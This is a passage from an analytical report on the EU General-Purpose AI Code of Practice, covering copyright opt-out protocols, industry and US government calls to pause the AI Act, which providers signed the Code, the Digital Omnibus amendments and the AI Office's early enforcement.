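Under the second draft, a provider that obeyed robots.txt would still have had to make best efforts to identify other machine-readable opt-outs. It is debatable whether an opt-out written in ordinary language in a site's terms counts as machine-readable. Software that understands prose could find it, but "widely used industry standards" did not require crawlers to read every site's terms.

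Under the third draft, the provider could copy the articles and still keep its commitment, because the publisher's written terms are not a standardised or generally agreed protocol. The same is true under the final Code's opt-out measure. However, both texts preserve the publisher's right to opt out in any appropriate manner, and the final Code directs the provider to check national law itself. The provider could therefore follow the Code and still infringe copyright if a court accepted the written terms as a valid opt-out.

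German courts considered a similar conflict when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that builds training datasets, for copying a picture from an agency site whose terms prohibited automated use. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court held that the written terms had not been a valid machine-readable opt-out when LAION copied the picture in 2021. The date matters because software has since become much better at interpreting ordinary language. González Otero's *AI and copyright* describes the open problem as turning "machine-readable" opt-outs into "machine-actionable" ones.

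If the provider bought the same articles in a dataset, under the second draft it would ask the supplier for assurances about opt-outs and test whether they were plausible, which might well reveal the written terms. Under the third draft it would ask whether the supplier's crawler had obeyed robots.txt, learn that it had, and not need to check further. The final Code has no specific step for this purchase. The provider must still have a copyright policy and comply with the law, but it has to work out for itself what that means for the articles.

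### Copying outside the EU

Google wanted the Code to exclude extraterritorial effects. Microsoft also complained that the second draft treated recitals as enforceable duties. Microsoft was right about the drafting, because the second draft kept the first draft's statement, taken from recital 106, that the copyright duty applies wherever the copying takes place. The third draft and the final chapter omit it.

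Its removal changed less than the companies might have hoped, because recital 106 still guides how the article is interpreted. The duty applies to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which is an act inside the EU even if the model was trained elsewhere. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* relies on the recital's interpretation and rejects the claim that the duty is extraterritorial. Critics can still object that this gives EU rules worldwide influence over training, since few companies would want to train a separate model for Europe.

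In July 2026 the German digital association Bitkom argued that developers cannot feasibly comply with several inconsistent laws for one act of training. When one country permits copying that another prohibits, a developer can follow the stricter rule, though it would lose some data. Bitkom's argument would be true if one country required the copying that another prohibited.

### Outputs, and what CCIA Europe said had worsened

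Large providers objected that the term "overfitting" was too vague and that models needed some of it to perform properly, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Overfitting means that a model fits its training data too closely, whereas the legal concern is that the model reproduces protected works. The third draft addressed memorisation instead, and the final version requires safeguards against infringing reproduction. COMMUNIA thought any measure on outputs went beyond Article 53(1)(c), which it read as concerning the data going into a model. But the article requires a policy on copyright law generally and mentions opt-outs "in particular", so it can reasonably be read to cover outputs.

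When the final Code appeared, CCIA Europe said the copyright section "has worsened, with new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit". Its examples were complaint handling, requirements for search engines and vague processes for developing opt-outs, none of which was new.

The Code had covered complaint handling since the first draft, but the final version added a duty to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are manifestly unfounded or repeat one the provider has already answered. This is more work for providers, but a complaints system would be of little use if nobody had to act on complaints.

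The search engine clause also dates from the first draft. From the second draft onwards, it encouraged companies that run a search engine to make sure that opting out of AI training doesn't harm a site's position in search. The final wording is narrower, covering only direct adverse effects on indexing, and it is still an encouragement, so calling it a "requirement" was wrong.

The third draft included the EU-level process for agreeing on opt-outs. CCIA Europe had more reason to worry about this process, because removing "best efforts" meant signatories would have to obey whatever protocols it produced. Its statement did not mention that the drafters had dropped the dataset measure, which Google and Microsoft had opposed.

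### The search for an agreed list

The Commission began that process with a consultation, which closed on 23 January 2026 after an extension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026). It planned to hold workshops next and then publish a list of protocols, which it would review at least every two years. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* describes the protocols as ones that signatories "and other providers must respect", so the outcome also mattered to companies that had not signed the Code.

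Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), its reply to the consultation, found fault with all seven opt-out methods it assessed. One was the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a machine-readable notice for websites, which Bitkom said had less than 3 percent uptake. Another used C2PA, a system for recording a file's origin, and had fewer than 50 signed images. Bitkom objected that websites often strip such metadata and that a signature shows who signed a file, not who owns the rights. It criticised a central "do not train" registry for outages and for letting people register works they don't own.

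If the uptake figures are right, neither TDMRep nor C2PA opt-outs meet the Code's "widely adopted by rightsholders" test. But low uptake is weak evidence that a protocol could never work, because rightsholders have little reason to adopt a signal that AI companies aren't obliged to read. The companies then cite low adoption as a reason not to read it. The metadata problem is more serious because it would remain even if everyone adopted the protocol.

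The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. CCIA Europe's Boniface de Champris, in *Copyright & AI* (2026), complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. Signatories, however, had a standing invitation. De Champris wanted the Commission to leave the work to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. There appears to have been no agreed list by early December 2026. For now, the strict duty in the final Code covers robots.txt and any other appropriate protocol that a recognised standards organisation has adopted.

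Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright?* (July 2026) defends robots.txt as the most scalable option and cites a study that found it on almost 84 percent of the sites measured. That figure is evidence that publishers are familiar with robots.txt, but it doesn't measure how many use it to refuse AI training. Bitkom concedes that robots.txt was not designed for generative AI and can only allow or disallow access. It points to IETF work on a vocabulary for AI preferences, but warns that too many opt-out channels would raise costs for small firms.

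The Commission is also studying a registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). This could help a songwriter whose music appears on other people's sites. Bitkom opposes a registry partly because developers could not assume that an unregistered work was free to use. It also opposes proposals to presume that a provider used a protected work unless the provider proves otherwise. Such a presumption would reverse the burden of proof, unlike the measures Microsoft criticised in 2025.

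Both Bitkom and the Commission expected the Court of Justice to clarify the exception in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He still took the view that the exception generally permits training unless rightsholders opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The Court has not yet ruled. If it follows his recommendation, providers and publishers will have to wait for another case to learn what counts as a valid opt-out.

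## Who asked for a pause, what did the US government want, and what followed?

From April 2025, critics of the drafts also began to attack the AI Act's timetable. "Stop the clock" became a catch-all phrase for their requests, but some critics wanted to pause the whole Act and others only certain duties or the Code, and the pauses they wanted varied in length.

| Who asked | When | What to pause | For how long | Main reason |
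|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Mission to the EU | April 2025 | Implementation of the whole Act, according to press reports | Until the EU dealt with US concerns | The third draft was burdensome and went beyond the Act |
| CCIA Europe | 26 June 2025 | Implementation of the Act, including the GPAI duties | Until the missing guidance and standards were ready | Companies lacked legal certainty |
| Chief executives of European companies | 3 July 2025 | Duties for GPAI models and for high-risk AI systems | Two years | The rules were unclear and overlapping, and needed simplifying |
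| Google and other companies | By early July 2025 | Compliance with the Code | A grace period of unreported length | Time to comply |

Some EU governments, as well as companies and the US government, raised the idea of a pause. According to IAPP, the news service of an association of privacy professionals, Poland suggested a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers in early June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years.

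### What is known about the US letter

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported on 26 April that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that the Commission received a letter from the US Mission to the EU. The Mission had not published the letter, so accounts of its contents come from journalists who obtained it and from unnamed people who described it.

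MLex, a news service that covers regulation, was the first to report the letter. On 25 April, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission had sent it to the Commission and several European governments to object to adopting the Code in its current form. Four days later, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a detailed commentary that MLex had seen. The commentary was part of a démarche, a formal diplomatic approach, in which the US asked the Commission to pause implementation of the Act or at least fix the Code's flaws. The US wanted a more flexible and less prescriptive Code, closer alignment with the Act, stronger protection for trade secrets and a clearer relationship with EU copyright law.

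POLITICO also obtained the letter. Haeck quotes its complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and its call for changes "to better enable AI innovation".

Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* relies on unnamed people for the contents. One of them said the US had called the Code excessively burdensome and wanted the entire Act put on hold unless the EU addressed its concerns. A longer version by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, adds that the US offered EU officials access to its technology experts.

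Both MLex and Bloomberg therefore suggest that the US would have settled for changes to the Code. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* said the US insisted that the Code be withdrawn, but this seems to overstate the Bloomberg report it was based on. It would also have been odd for the US to offer experts to discuss a text it only wanted scrapped.

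The US points on trade secrets and alignment with the Act closely match those in the papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to the German government. The US request on copyright is vaguer and smaller, since it wanted the Code's relationship to copyright law clarified, while Microsoft proposed deleting two measures. No public account identifies the "several elements" that the US could not find in the Act, so this objection is harder to assess than the companies' own.

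The similarity doesn't show that companies wrote the letter, but at least one, Meta, had said it would brief the US government. In February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, told a Brussels event that the administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience".

An unnamed AI Office official said in May that the change of US administration had not affected how US companies engaged with the Code, and described the companies as "very proactive" (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official attributed the missed May deadline to requests for longer consultations. The official was responsible for the process and so had an interest in saying it was going well, but most of the large US providers later signed the Code.

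It is unclear whether the letter changed the Code. A leading AI scientist urged the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*. The final text gave trade secrets more protection, but companies had been asking for that since at least February, and the changes to the copyright chapter did not all favour them.

### The requests of June and July 2025

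On 26 June, CCIA Europe called on the EU's heads of state and government, who were meeting in Brussels, to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". The GPAI duties began to apply just over five weeks later. The association argued that essential guidance was missing and that a rushed start would put the economic benefits of AI at risk.

The pause CCIA Europe wanted had no fixed end, because it would have lasted while necessary standards were unavailable or delayed. The technical standards under the Act are mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the GPAI duties could have been on hold long after the Code, the guidelines and the training summary template were ready.

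The chief executives sent their letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 3 July. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies. They proposed a "two-year clock-stop" to allow "for reasonable implementation by companies, and for further simplification of the new rules", according to Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The pause would have covered the GPAI duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. Days earlier, dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, had published a separate letter asking the EU to pause enforcement, according to BeBeez.

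Reports differ on how many people signed the chief executives' letter. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, counted the heads of 44 companies on the day of publication. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, counted 49 business leaders. The counts may differ because some leave out associations or because more people signed after publication.

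The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, which are better known for using AI than for developing general-purpose models. The French developer Mistral was an exception. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and their effect on "the ability of all industries to deploy AI". The letter is good evidence that large European companies were worried about the Act as a whole, but it adds little to the case against the Code's transparency and copyright chapters.

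### The Commission's refusal

Regnier answered on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", IAPP reported. He said the Commission had to uphold the deadlines in the Act.

This answer was legally sound, because the dates are written into the Act. The Commission could propose new ones but needed the European Parliament and the Council to adopt them. The chief executives published their letter thirty days before the GPAI duties began to apply. When the Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, Parliament and the Council took almost eight months to adopt them.

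The Commission had been less firm just before its refusal. According to heise, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone further parts of the Act, but would consider this only if the Code was not ready in time. The Code came out six days after Regnier's statement. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for a planned package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Regnier also said the Commission was considering the end of 2025 for implementing the Code, which would not have delayed the legal duties.

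CCIA Europe's best argument was that the guidance was late. On 10 July it correctly complained that the guidelines on how the rules applied were still missing. The Commission published the guidelines later that month, and released the training summary template only nine days before the duty to publish a summary began. A provider that launched a model in early August had very little time to compile the information.

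Late guidance is a better reason for a delay of some months than for a two-year delay. Regnier was right that the duties had no grace period, but the Act already gave providers at least a year before the AI Office could fine them for a breach.

The Code's voluntary status partly supported both sides. Providers could comply with the law without the Code, so its delay did not make the law impossible to follow. But until the Code was finished, each provider had to work out the details of its copyright policy alone.

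Civil society groups opposed any delay. In July 2025 academics and organisations signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a delay would help companies that wanted less regulation overall. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

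### Who signed, and on what terms?

Once the final Code was released, each provider had to decide whether to sign it. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said model providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Benifei and four other members of the Parliament also complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency. They objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Parliament was not consulted on the changes.

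In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. xAI, the Grok developer that Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Google signed with reservations about the subjects it had raised during the drafting. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned on 30 July 2025 that departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in April that the Code could be helpful but might not be if "too many things" in it competed with each other.

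Kaplan had called an earlier draft "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025. After the final version appeared, he announced that Meta would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The AI Office official whom Kroet interviewed in May had said that companies committing only to parts of the Code would have to "fulfil their obligation in a different way". xAI, which signed only part of the Code, therefore had to show in other ways that it met the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta had to do so for all of its duties.

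CCIA Europe repeated its argument that, without improvements, signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Regnier had said earlier that they would also "benefit from increased trust". Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that non-signatories need considerable effort to prove that their own methods are equally effective.

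Amazon and Google, both members of CCIA Europe, signed anyway, which counts against the association's claim. They may have signed partly to avoid closer scrutiny, but avoiding it would also be an advantage over non-signatories.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The legislators granted part of what the chief executives wanted, but not the part that concerned GPAI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This delayed the high-risk duties due in August 2026 by at least sixteen months.

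The Omnibus did not suspend or defer the GPAI duties, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 53 is unchanged. The Omnibus lets smaller companies file simpler technical documentation, but only for high-risk systems and not under the GPAI annexes.

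Its amendment to Article 56 removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and must publish its assessment.

Another amendment expands the AI Office's role by making it exclusively responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company such as Google therefore answers to the same regulator for its models and many of the products it builds on them.

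### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned, and cover all the Article 53 duties (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

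The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU. He infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation by now, and to have signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Office uses the Code as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. This would further weaken CCIA Europe's claim that non-signatories are better off, but it would also give some support to the companies' fear that the Code would be voluntary only in name.

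Copyright was a large part of this first round. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises that report, describes a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and the training summary. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* gives the same figure but applies it to the safety and copyright requests together. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Meta or xAI had to explain how they comply without the Code's copyright chapter.

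The Office has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission proposed adding 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, wanted the Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That would leave it less time to check other providers' documentation and copyright policies.

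Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations. By early December, the Commission appears to have announced no fines for breaches of the GPAI duties.

The US government continued to criticise EU digital rules in 2026, but its best-known complaint was about the Digital Markets Act, a separate law that regulates competition on large platforms. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under that act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". No new US request to pause the GPAI duties appears to have become public since the April 2025 letter. Industry pressure on the copyright duties has shifted to the Commission's planned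 list of opt-out protocols.
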